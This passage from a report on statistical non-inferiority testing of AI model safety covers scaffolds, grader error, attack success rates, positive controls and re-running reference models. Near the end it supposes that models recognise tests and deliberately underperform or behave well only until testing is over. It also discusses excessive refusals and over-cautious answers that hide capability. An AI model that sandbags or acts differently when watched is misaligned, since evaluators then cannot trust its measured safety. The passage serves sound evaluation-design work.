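- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers

Three of the four benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ, 800 items), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA, 817 items) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes (500 items). The fourth, XSTest/OR-Bench (500 items), checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained. Before collecting the data, Gringras registered a margin of ±2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy.

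The table compares each model with a scaffold to the same model without one. Scores are the share of answers that are safe, so a negative change means the model gave fewer safe answers with the scaffold. Intervals are 90%, except for the pooled map-reduce result, which has a 95% interval. "Pass" means the result is non-inferior, with the lower end of its interval above −2.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
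|---|---|---|---|
| All four, pooled | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.3), pass | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.3), pass | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4), fail |
| Bias | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3), pass | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5), fail | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5), fail |
| Misconceptions | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3), pass | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1), pass | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1), fail |
| Sycophancy | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7), pass | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3), pass | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1), pass |
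| Refusals | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1), fail | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3), pass | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4), pass |

Only four of the twelve separate comparisons pass Gringras's equivalence tests. Eight pass the one-sided test, because it does not penalise improvements. Under either test, two of the three scaffolds pass when the benchmarks are pooled, but none passes on all four benchmarks individually.

### How a pooled pass hides a failure

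The pooled change is the average of the benchmark changes, weighted by the number of items in each benchmark. ReAct's loss of 5.2 points on 500 refusal items is a loss of about 1 point across all 2,617 items, and small gains elsewhere reduce it further. The critic's gain on misconceptions largely offsets its loss of 7.6 points on bias. A developer could change the pooled verdict by changing how many items each benchmark contributes.

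A single benchmark score can combine changes that should be kept separate. Three-quarters of the refusal items are harmless requests that a model should answer, so a scaffold can improve the score by making models refuse less often overall. Map-reduce raised this score by 6.7 points, but with it Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of the unsafe prompts, down from 94.4%. That fall matters more than the rise in the overall score when assessing whether harm has increased.

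The bias result has the opposite problem. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contained the answer, and rose slightly on questions where the right answer was "cannot be determined". In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions to look for bias made models say "cannot be determined" much more often when the passage did contain the answer. The 7.6-point loss therefore probably reflects excessive caution more than prejudice, but it still fails the non-inferiority margin because the scoring rule counts both as unsafe.

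Pooling results across models can also hide declines in individual models. ReAct passes overall, but Mistral's score fell by 2.8 points and Gemini's by 2.3, so neither could pass by itself. Models differed most on sycophancy under map-reduce. On the same 500 items, Opus's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The pooled change is close to zero, so it would not alert someone deploying Opus in this scaffold to the decline.

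These interactions can reverse a comparison between two models. Without a scaffold, Opus (the candidate) gives sycophantic answers 6.5 points less often than GPT-5.2 (the reference) and passes a non-inferiority test at any margin. Under map-reduce, Opus gives them 13.6 points more often.

Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. Both figures describe average shifts common to all the models, which cancel when two models take the same test, so neither shows how much these choices affect a comparison between models. Interactions matter more for a non-inferiority test. The interaction between model and benchmark explains 1.9% of the variation, slightly more than the 1.5% explained by average differences between models. A candidate's standing therefore depends at least as much on which benchmark the developer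 picks as on how safe the model is on average.

Map-reduce usually removed the answer options before the sub-questions reached the model, so part of the loss comes from the change in question format. When Gringras restored the options on 200 items, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. People seldom send a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so a deployed system might not suffer this loss. ReAct's pass is weak evidence about real agents, because the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the runs, and the tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.

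Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also the main tool for building the evaluation software. Excluding its results reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, still far outside the margin.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five of the models 220 items in two versions, one with answer options and one without. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on misconceptions and 19.6 on sycophancy, but lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test by 9.2. All four changes were more than twice the 2-point margin.

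Removing the answer options raised some models' scores more than others', so it can change how models compare. On bias, four of the models gained between 3.3 and 4.2 points, but GPT-5.2 gained 9.2. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 gained 2.9 points and Opus gained 32.9, so GPT-5.2 was 15 points ahead of Opus with answer options and 15 points behind without them.

This part of the study used only 70 sycophancy items. They may not be typical, because Opus scored higher than GPT-5.2 on 500 items in the main study, which also used multiple choice. Gringras also extracted a letter from the multiple-choice answers but used an AI grader for the open ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring rule. Since the same items appear in both versions, the reversal is still good evidence that format and scoring together can decide which model looks safer.

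### What the scoring rule can do by itself

The main study scored the same answers under two rules. An early version of the paper identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, although the registered plan called for an AI grader. Gringras later rescored the answers as planned. Of five exploratory findings, one remained largely unchanged. The phrase search had created, reversed or exaggerated the other four. One model had seemed to become 14.2 points less firm on borderline requests, but under the AI grader's scores it became 3.6 points firmer.

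Rules for extracting a letter from an answer can fail just as badly, though they look more objective. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before answering, and its measured accuracy on bias questions rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when the rule took the last letter it mentioned instead of an earlier one. Singh found a similar case in which an extraction rule moved accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. Elsewhere in Gringras's code, a rule treated the pronoun "I" in "I can determine that..." as answer option I. This error produced a 48-point gap between two scaffolds, which shrank to 15 points once the rule accepted only valid options.

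The result also depends on how unreadable answers are scored. Gringras counted them as unsafe in the main analysis. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemini's score with ReAct falls by 1.6 points under this rule but rises by 0.6 points if unreadable answers are left out. Leaving them out also shrinks the loss for Opus with map-reduce from 14.7 points to 10.7. Both rules are defensible, since an unreadable answer is a real failure of the product but usually harms nobody. In a close case, a developer who can pick the rule after seeing the results can determine the outcome of the test.

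Some reported sensitivity to prompts is a product of crude scoring. Gringras cites a 2024 study by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, which found that rewording a multiple-choice question affects a model less when testers read its written answer than when they score the probability it assigns to the first word or symbol. In the format experiment, one scaffold passed the full question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. The number of safe or correct answers stayed at 772 out of 1,100 in the multiple-choice format and fell only from 843 to 837 in the open-ended format. A model's answers can be fairly stable when the question stays intact and the scoring is sound. Crude scoring does not explain the sycophancy results under map-reduce, where the same extraction rule scored both conditions and two models moved by more than 15 points in opposite directions.

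### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers often test safeguards by having people or programs try to elicit harmful answers. They then report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a grader scores as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two such rates is meaningful if they estimate comparable underlying quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity.

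They compare breaking the first condition to running a trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. No doctor would accept this, but the same mistake is easy to make with attack success rates because "success" can mean that one answer was harmful or that at least one of many was. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 in which the first figure, in effect, counted a success if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second used a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

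A non-inferiority test should give both models the same number of tries per request, but the choice of number can still decide the result. Suppose the reference always gives a harmful answer to 2% of requests and never to the rest, while the candidate has a 2% chance of giving one to every request. With one try per request, both have a rate of 2%. With 50 tries, the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer is still 2% for the reference but 64% for the candidate. One try is a reasonable measure if the developer is worried about ordinary users, but the candidate is far worse against a persistent attacker, and a test with one try per request cannot detect this however many requests it includes.

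The second condition can fail because of the requests themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that answering some of them, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps, would break no reasonable policy. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activity category clearly violated the policy it was meant to test. Preregistration does not prevent this kind of error. Gringras found that the sycophancy items in the original plan actually tested factual knowledge about AI, and had to replace them.

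Validity also depends on the grader. Let α be a model's true harm rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. A developer who checked only the grader's overall accuracy would miss this difference.

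At low harm rates, false alarms dominate, because nearly all the answers are harmless. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers from either model but wrongly flags 3% of the reference's harmless answers and 1% of the candidate's. If the true harm rates are 2% and 4%, the measured rates are 4.7% and 4.6%. The candidate is twice as harmful and appears marginally safer, and a larger test would only make the developer more confident in that result. (Errors that affect both models equally have a different effect, which is to shrink the measured difference.)

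The remedy is to have people grade a sample of each model's answers, estimate TPR and FPR for each model separately, and solve the equation for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. The correction adds uncertainty, which the confidence interval must include. With a harm rate near 2%, even a small error in the estimated false positive rate is large relative to a sensible margin. It may therefore be cheaper to have people check every answer the grader flags, plus a sample of those it doesn't.

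### An early case: o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

A reanalysis of results for two 2024 models shows how much the grader can matter. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that reasoning models like o1 resisted harmful requests better than existing models and refused fewer harmless ones. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results on two public test sets could support this claim for o1 compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to estimate the counts by measuring a published figure.

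On 250 harmless requests, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Claude to 222, which gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the difference. On 313 harmful requests, an automatic grader marked 274 of o1's responses and 247 of Claude's as correct, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. Guan and colleagues also had people grade the responses to the harmful requests. With those grades, o1 was correct 92% of the time and Claude 90%, and the p-value rises to about 0.38. The automatic grader had underestimated Claude's rate by about 11 points and o1's by only 4.5.

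Changing the grader changes the result of a non-inferiority calculation on the same figures. With Claude as the candidate and o1 as the reference, the one-sided 95% upper limit for Claude's additional failures is about 13.5 points with the automatic grader and about 5.8 points with human grading. If o1 is the candidate instead, human grading gives an upper limit of about 1.8 points, so o1 narrowly passes at a margin of 2 points.

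These calculations are unpaired, like those of Beyer and colleagues, because they start from totals rather than item-by-item results. Beyer and colleagues also say that the original findings remain well supported, because OpenAI had larger internal test sets. But they argue that the public data, which outsiders must rely on, could not establish the claim.

Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used automatic graders on more than 5 million answers from 25 models. The disagreement between the graders varied by as much as 24 points from model to model, so at least one grader must be biased for or against particular models.

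Technical settings can have similar effects. In a test of one small model with 100 requests, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on which reasonable options were chosen for the conversation template, the input filtering and the precision of the stored numbers. Some of that spread is probably due to chance. A developer can't always remove the problem by using identical settings, because two models often require different templates.

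### Treating wordings and formats as a sample

If the developer wants to make a claim about prompts in general, the test has to include varied wordings and formats, and the analysis has to treat them as a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that evaluators often report a plain average without saying which they mean. The report compares plain averages with generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source.

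A mixed model for the comparison of a candidate and a reference could be

log-odds of harm = β_0 + β_1 × candidate + u_prompt + v_format + w_format × candidate,

where "candidate" is 1 for the candidate and 0 for the reference. The terms u, v and w are random effects: the analysis treats them as draws from distributions and estimates how widely each varies. Some prompts are riskier for both models (u), and so are some formats (v). The term w allows a format to affect the candidate differently, and its spread adds to the uncertainty about β_1, the average difference between the models. The non-inferiority test then compares the upper limit for β_1 with the margin. For rare harms, a relative margin of 1.3 corresponds to about 0.26 on this scale, the natural logarithm of 1.3.

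A mixed model solves the problem only if it includes the right terms. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random effect, which accounts for some prompts being harder in every condition. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) estimates how the labels and separators of answer options change accuracy on questions about images, averaged across models. This average effect cancels when two models are compared. Without a term like w, the analysis would assume that the difference between two models is the same in every format, and the interval would be too narrow.

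The next table shows what testing a sample of formats can achieve. It assumes that the true increase has a standard deviation of 2 points across formats, that the models' scores differ on 2% of prompts, and that the observed average increase is zero.

| Test | Standard error, in points | One-sided 95% upper limit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 format, 500 prompts | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 format, 50,000 prompts | 2.0 | 3.3 |
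| 10 formats, 50 prompts each | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 formats, 500 prompts each | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Using 100 times as many prompts in one format barely lowers the upper limit, but spreading the original 500 over ten formats brings it below 2 points with almost no extra work. These limits assume that the developer already knows how much the increase varies between formats. If the developer has to estimate that variation from the ten formats, the third row's limit rises to about 1.6. With three formats and the same 500 prompts, the limit would be about 3.8, so a handful of formats can't support a claim about formats in general.

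The method also assumes that the chosen formats resemble those people will use. A developer could list plausible wordings and layouts, perhaps from records of real use, and draw from the list at random. The result would still be an average across formats. Attackers look for the wording that works best on the candidate, so the average is weak evidence of how the model will fare against them.

### Testing each configuration in use

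When the developer knows exactly how people will use the model, the candidate should have to pass in each configuration, not just on average, as it must in each category of harm. If the model will run in a chat window, a coding tool and a customer-service agent, those three are the full set of uses rather than a sample from a larger one, and good results in two do not compensate for a failure in the third. Requiring a pass in each configuration again takes more data.

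A new release often changes the scaffold along with the model. For a claim about the product, the developer should then compare the old model in its old scaffold with the new model in its new one. Running both models in the old scaffold isolates the effect of the model, but the result may be misleading if engineers tuned that scaffold to the old model. The new model could appear harmless only because it fails tasks that it would complete in its own scaffold.

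The developer should also set the scoring rule before running the candidate, including the grader, its instructions, the number of tries and how to treat unreadable answers. A rule set in advance can still contain a mistake, as the misread "I" shows. Gringras found that error by reading raw answers alongside their scores, after a systematic comparison of different analysis choices had missed it. It is safest to look for such errors before the official test, using answers from the reference and other existing models. If one turns up later, the developer can correct it for both models and publish the verdict under the original and corrected rules.

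Repeating an analysis under other reasonable choices also shows how much the verdict depends on them. Gringras repeated the main analysis with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers. Map-reduce was significantly worse than direct prompting in all 18, so that result does not depend on any of these choices. The differences for the critic and ReAct were significant in only 15 and 12, respectively. A candidate that passes under the registered rule but fails under several equally reasonable ones has passed only narrowly, even if its confidence interval is well inside the margin.

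A developer that sells access to its model can't test every scaffold its customers will build. It can test the common ones and limit its claim to those. Customers with unusual scaffolds would then have to compare the old and new models themselves.

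## Would the evaluation have detected a riskier model?

If a candidate passes in every category and configuration, under a scoring rule fixed in advance, it and the earlier model may be about equally risky. But they would also get similar scores if the evaluation could not tell a risky model from a safe one.

Assay sensitivity is the clinical research term for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one, as defined in FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US text of the ICH E10 guideline. A trial that finds one drug better than another has shown that it can detect a difference. A successful non-inferiority trial has only ruled out a large difference, and its data usually don't show that it could have detected one.

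### Why carelessness can help a candidate pass

Careless errors that make the two groups in a trial more alike can hide a real difference between the drugs. This tends to make a superiority trial fail, but it helps a non-inferiority trial succeed. Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". In their extreme example, faulty randomisation leaves each group with half its patients on the new drug and half on the old one. The two groups then do about equally well whatever the drugs do, so the new drug passes.

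An AI developer could make the same mistake by misconfiguring the evaluation so that both sets of prompts go to the same model. The effect would be much the same if the developer left on a content filter that blocks nearly every harmful answer before it reaches the grader.

FDA points out that errors that only add variance widen the confidence interval and make non-inferiority harder to show. Misclassified outcomes, or patients who don't take their drug, make it easier to show because they shrink the measured difference. A developer who has to pass a non-inferiority test therefore has a good reason to collect enough data, but a much weaker reason to fix an insensitive measurement. EMA warns that usually nobody can tell how large the resulting bias is, and that doubtful assay sensitivity may make the whole comparison uninterpretable.

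### Random grading errors

Grading errors show the problem in its simplest form. In the earlier formula for the measured harm rate, TPR is the grader's sensitivity, and 1 − FPR is its specificity, the share of harmless outputs it correctly leaves alone. Collecting the terms in the true harm rate α, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × α.

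If the grader is equally accurate on both models, the first term is the same for both and drops out of the comparison:

measured increase = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true increase.

The factor in brackets is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The table applies it to a reference with a true harm rate of 2% and a candidate with one of 4%.

| Grader | Measured rates (reference, candidate) | Measured increase, in points | Measured ratio |
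|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2%, 4% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Misses 40% of harmful outputs | 1.2%, 2.4% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Flags 2% of harmless outputs | 3.96%, 5.92% | 1.96 | 1.5 |
| Makes both kinds of error | 3.16%, 4.32% | 1.16 | 1.4 |

With the last grader, which has 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a real increase of 2 points is measured as 1.16 points and can pass a margin of 1.5 points. A riskier model can also pass a ratio margin. Missed harms don't change the ratio of the two models' rates, but false alarms add a similar amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1.

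With the grader in the last row, more data makes the riskier candidate more likely to pass. Suppose each model answers its own random sample of 5,000 prompts. The candidate would pass the test at the 1.5-point margin less than 0.1% of the time with a perfect grader, but about 23% of the time with the grader in the last row. With 50,000 prompts per model, the pass rate with that grader would rise to about 88%.

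Real graders are not much better than this one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automatic grader with human labels on 600 attempts to break models' safeguards. The grader missed 23.6% of the successful attempts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. These errors would shrink a measured difference to about 0.74 of its true size, so a 2-point increase would appear as 1.48 points. In biology the grader missed 33% of successful attempts, though the human labellers were not subject experts and may also have made mistakes.

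Borderline answers are harder to grade. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses, most of them cases on which the main grader had contradicted itself or abstained. The automatic labels caught 69% of the responses this person considered harmful and wrongly flagged 60 of the 124 considered harmless. The factor for these responses is only about 0.2. It should be higher for ordinary responses, but the evaluation would understate the added risk of a candidate whose new failures are mostly borderline. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,442 human-verified samples, AI graders were on average only slightly better than chance at judging the results of adversarial attacks, so they would barely distinguish a riskier model from a safer one.

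Once the developer knows the grader's error rates from human labels, it can shrink the margin by the same factor instead of correcting both harm rates. For the grader in the last row, a true margin of 1.5 points becomes 0.87 points on the measured scale.

Estimating the grader's error rates on one model's answers and using them for both models requires fewer labels, but it can make the comparison badly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which one small model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on a set of biology questions. An AI grader's raw scores put the better model 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was nearly useless on the better model's answers (a factor of 0.09) and somewhat better on the other's (0.38).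 Using separate error rates in the same formula removed the false confidence, but the interval became too wide to be useful. The task was marking answers right or wrong, not harmful or harmless, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Tests that give risky and safe models the same score

Even a perfect grader can't detect a difference between the models if the test prompts don't bring it out. Suppose 90% of the prompts are so crude that both models always refuse them. On the other 10%, the reference fails 5% of the time and the candidate 15%. The overall harm rates are then 0.5% and 1.5%. With enough prompts, the candidate would pass a test with a margin of 2 percentage points, even though it fails three times as often on the only prompts that distinguish the models. A margin on the ratio of the two rates would catch this, because the crude prompts lower both rates by the same factor. FDA describes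 a similar problem in drug trials, where a drug can't show an effect in patients who would have recovered without it.

Weak attempts to draw out an ability also shrink the measured difference between two models. With poor tools, both models might complete 5% of a set of dangerous tasks, while with better tools the reference might complete 10% and the candidate 40%. Poor tools leave more of the more capable model's ability unmeasured, so they are likely to bias the test towards finding the candidate no riskier.

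Refusals can hide an ability in the same way. Suppose the reference attempts every task and completes 40%, while the candidate could complete 60% but refuses a third of those. If refusals count as failures, both score 40%, even though the candidate is more capable for anyone who gets around its refusals.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran into this problem when it tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The version it tested on a protein-design workflow refused so often on most of the tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining runs. On a test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, yet both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. If refusals counted as wrong answers, Opus 4 could not have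 scored above 10%.

Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio did in its corrected scores, is better for measuring ability, but each model is then scored on a different set of questions. The questions a model answers may be easier or harder than the ones it refuses. A cleaner comparison would use versions of both models without refusal training.

SecureBio also found that some answers gave help despite containing a refusal. On one planning task, every run contained a refusal statement, but many answers then offered an "alternative" that met much of the scoring rubric. A grader that treats every refusal as harmless would miss this help. SecureBio did not systematically test whether determined users could get past the refusals, so its results can't show how much of the ability hidden by refusals such users would reach.

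Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Some recent system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models, report signs of this, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. This matters most for a comparison when the two models differ in this respect. Suppose that in real use the harm rates are 2% for the reference and 4% for the candidate, and that each model causes no harm whenever it recognises a test. If the reference recognises 10% of test prompts and the candidate 60%, the measured rates are 1.8% and 1.6%, so the candidate looks slightly safer. Unequal test recognition can therefore reverse a difference, whereas random grading errors that affect both models equally can only shrink it. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not fix this.

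### Adding a model known to be riskier

The usual remedy in medicine is a three-arm trial, which compares the new drug, the old drug and a placebo. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial can evidently detect an effect. The placebo can't provide this check when the claim is that a drug does *not* cause some harm, because the placebo doesn't cause the harm either. FDA says that a study of such a claim should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the harm.

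Companies already do this when they test whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, a phase of the heartbeat. They usually give some participants moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen it, as Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity* explains. If the study doesn't detect moxifloxacin's effect, its failure to detect one from the new drug is only weak evidence that the new drug has none.

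An AI developer can copy this design by testing three models on the same items: the reference, the candidate, and a positive control, which is a model known to be riskier. The developer states in advance how much riskier the control should appear. If the evaluation can't separate the control from the reference, the candidate has not passed, however close its score is to the reference's. EMA likewise wants the protocol to say how assay sensitivity will be assessed, and it expects the known effect to appear at about its usual size. The size matters because the difference between the control and the reference could be statistically significant even if the grader had halved it.

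The graders should not know which model produced which output. The FDA warns that assessors who know every patient is on a potentially active drug may tend to read the results as normal. Graders who know that every output comes from a carefully trained model could develop the same habit. Including the control gives them a reason to avoid it.

The reference model without its safeguards can serve as a control, but its harm rate might be 40% when the reference's is 2%. An evaluation can detect that difference and still miss an increase from 2% to 4%. The developer can create a control with any harm rate between 2% and 40% by mixing responses from the two models. If the unprotected model answers one randomly chosen prompt in 25 and the reference answers the rest, the mixture's harm rate is about 3.5%, which is 1.5 points above the reference's.

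A control placed exactly at the margin also allows a different test. The developer can show that the candidate is safer than the control, instead of showing that it is less than 1.5 points worse than the reference. With a perfect grader, the two claims are the same. With an imperfect one, the comparison with the control is much harder to pass by accident, because grading errors that blur the difference between models make it harder to show that one is safer.

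The grader with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity would give the control a measured rate of 4.03%. The candidate with a true rate of 4% would measure 4.32%, so it fails here, although it passed the ordinary 1.5-point test with the same grader. The developer also has a reason to improve the grader here, because showing with 80% power that a candidate as safe as the reference is safer than the control takes about 1,500 prompts per model with a perfect grader and about 5,700 with this one.

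### Two evaluations tested against known differences

Few AI evaluations include a planned positive control. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does, designed to compare models for use in Norway's public sector, where no suitable safety benchmark existed. One AI model plays the user in a short conversation, the model under test replies, and a third model grades the severity of any failure. The result is a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

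A check of the score compared open models of three sizes with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With the more reliable graders and simulated users, a randomly chosen run of the original model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of its altered copy at least 89% of the time, and always did so for some combinations of grader and simulated user. Which model was tested also explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of grader or simulated user did.

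In the same check, the smallest grader gave a pass or a low severity rating to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated high or critical, compared with about 10% for the two larger local graders. Gautam and colleagues point out that a grader can rank the models correctly while underrating their worst failures, so developers should check how it rates severe cases as well as whether it separates the control. They also found that changing the simulated user altered the differences between models as well as the general level of the scores. This is another case of weak elicitation, because a user who asks feeble questions gives the riskier model few chances to fail.

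The paper is too optimistic in claiming that scores for safe models settle to within about one point after ten runs. It bases this on averages of nine runs, which differed from the ten-run average by only 0.9 points. But the nine runs came from the same ten, so the two averages were bound to be close. A single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, which implies that the ten-run average has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 5 points, so even a candidate identical to the reference would usually fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. The method can clearly tell a model with safeguards from one without them, but ten runs are too few to detect small differences.

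*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of check. In this Microsoft study, which measured performance rather than safety, models had to turn 635 written rules for a contact centre into working software instructions. The researchers compared cheaper models with GPT-5.2, using an equivalence margin of 5 points that they had set in advance.

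| Model compared with GPT-5.2 | Difference in score, in points | 90% interval | Equivalent at 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat, with the new method | +0.8 | −2.0 to 3.6 | yes |
| GPT-4.1, best version | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | no |

GPT-4.1's whole interval lies below zero, so the evaluation detected a real deficit with the same rules, grader and sample size that it used for GPT-5.3-chat. This is better evidence of sensitivity than the rejection of GPT-4.1, which Iyer and colleagues cite to argue that the acceptance of GPT-5.3-chat reflects real parity "rather than low power". A rejection alone does not show that a test is sensitive, because low power makes an equivalence test fail. A very noisy test would have rejected GPT-4.1 too.

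This pattern is useful in a safety report. If a developer shows that the candidate passes and that a known riskier model is significantly worse on the same test at the same margin, they have answered the simplest objection, that any model would have passed. However, the GPT-4.1 gap was more than 8 points, so it is weaker evidence that the evaluation would have detected a gap of 5.

### What an obvious control leaves open

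Moxifloxacin, the control drug, usually lengthens the QT interval by 10 milliseconds or more, but the studies need to detect an increase of about 5. A study could therefore detect moxifloxacin's effect and still miss that of a drug half as strong, which is why Applied Clinical Trials stresses the size of the control's effect.

With AI models, the kind of fault matters as well as its size. A model without safeguards fails obviously on many kinds of requests, but a candidate's new fault might appear only in one language, in long conversations, or in code that looks correct. Mixing in a few answers from the unprotected model makes the control's failures rarer, but each failure is still just as obvious.

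This can undo the advantage of a control placed at the margin. Suppose the grader catches 90% of the unprotected model's harmful answers because they are so crude, but still only 60% of the other models'. The control's measured rate rises from 4.03% to 4.50%. The candidate with a true rate of 4% still has a measured rate of 4.32%, so it looks safer than the control and would pass a large enough test, even though its true rate is half a percentage point higher than the control's.

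Better controls would have faults like the ones the developer fears. One team could train several copies of the reference model, each with a different hidden fault, and a second team could evaluate them without knowing what to look for. If the second team found only two of ten faults, its failure to find one in the candidate would be weak evidence that the candidate had none. If it found nine, the evidence would be stronger, but only for the kinds of faults that the first team had thought of and managed to plant.

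Deliberate concealment is harder still. A positive control that never recognises a test will misbehave openly during it, so the evaluation will easily detect the problem. The same evaluation could miss a candidate that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. A positive control can therefore show that an evaluation is too insensitive to use, but not that it is sensitive enough to detect every fault.

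### Why the reference should be run again

The constancy assumption is that an old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. It can fail because ordinary care has improved, the patients are different, or the disease has become resistant to the drug.

*An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) tested the assumption on 236 reviews covering 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. In 58.5% of the reviews, later trials tended to show smaller effects than earlier ones. The estimated effect in the latest trial was about 12% smaller than the pooled effect of the trials before it. This estimate is uncertain because its confidence interval just includes no shrinkage, and the average correlation between effect and year was weak. Part of the decline may also come from early trials that were published because their results were unusually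 good. Whatever the cause, a margin based on the old effect would tend to be too generous.

Patrick Phillips went further in a 2026 talk to the Society for Clinical Trials, calling it "highly implausible" that a new trial could resemble the earlier ones in every respect, as the assumption requires.

AI developers who have kept the reference model can avoid much of this problem by running it again on the same day as the candidate, with the same prompts, tools, filters and grader. Relying on its old score is an unnecessary risk. Suppose the reference scored 2% a year ago with an accurate grader, and the developer has since switched to a cheaper one that misses half of all harmful outputs. A candidate with a true harm rate of 4% now scores 2% and appears to match the reference. If the developer ran the reference again, it would score 1%, showing that the candidate produces harmful outputs twice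 as often.

Using an old reference score can also make a candidate look too risky. If testers have found better attacks since the reference's release, a candidate tested with those attacks may score worse than the reference originally did, even when it resists them better than the reference does.

Conditions can differ even between recent tests, as they did in SecureBio's assessment. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful biology prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was tested with safety classifiers on, and OpenAI had switched them off for the GPT-5.5 versions. SecureBio rightly drew no clear conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once released.

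The old score is still worth keeping as a check. FDA treats an unusually high or low result for the old drug as a sign that something important about the trial has changed. Similarly, if the reference model scored 2% last year and scores 0.3% now, the developer should find out why before comparing the new model with it. The cause may be a new filter, a broken grader, or an unannounced update to the reference model under the same name.

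Rerunning the reference model leaves two problems. If the old test prompts are in the candidate's training data, the candidate may have learned to refuse those particular prompts, and the developer needs new prompts to find out how it handles others. The developer also cannot rerun the reference model's record of public use, which reflects the attackers and tools of its time.

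## What happens when each new model is compared only with the last one?

Once a developer releases a candidate, it becomes the reference for the next model, and any harm it added becomes part of the new baseline. This can lead to a gradual decline, which clinical researchers call biocreep.

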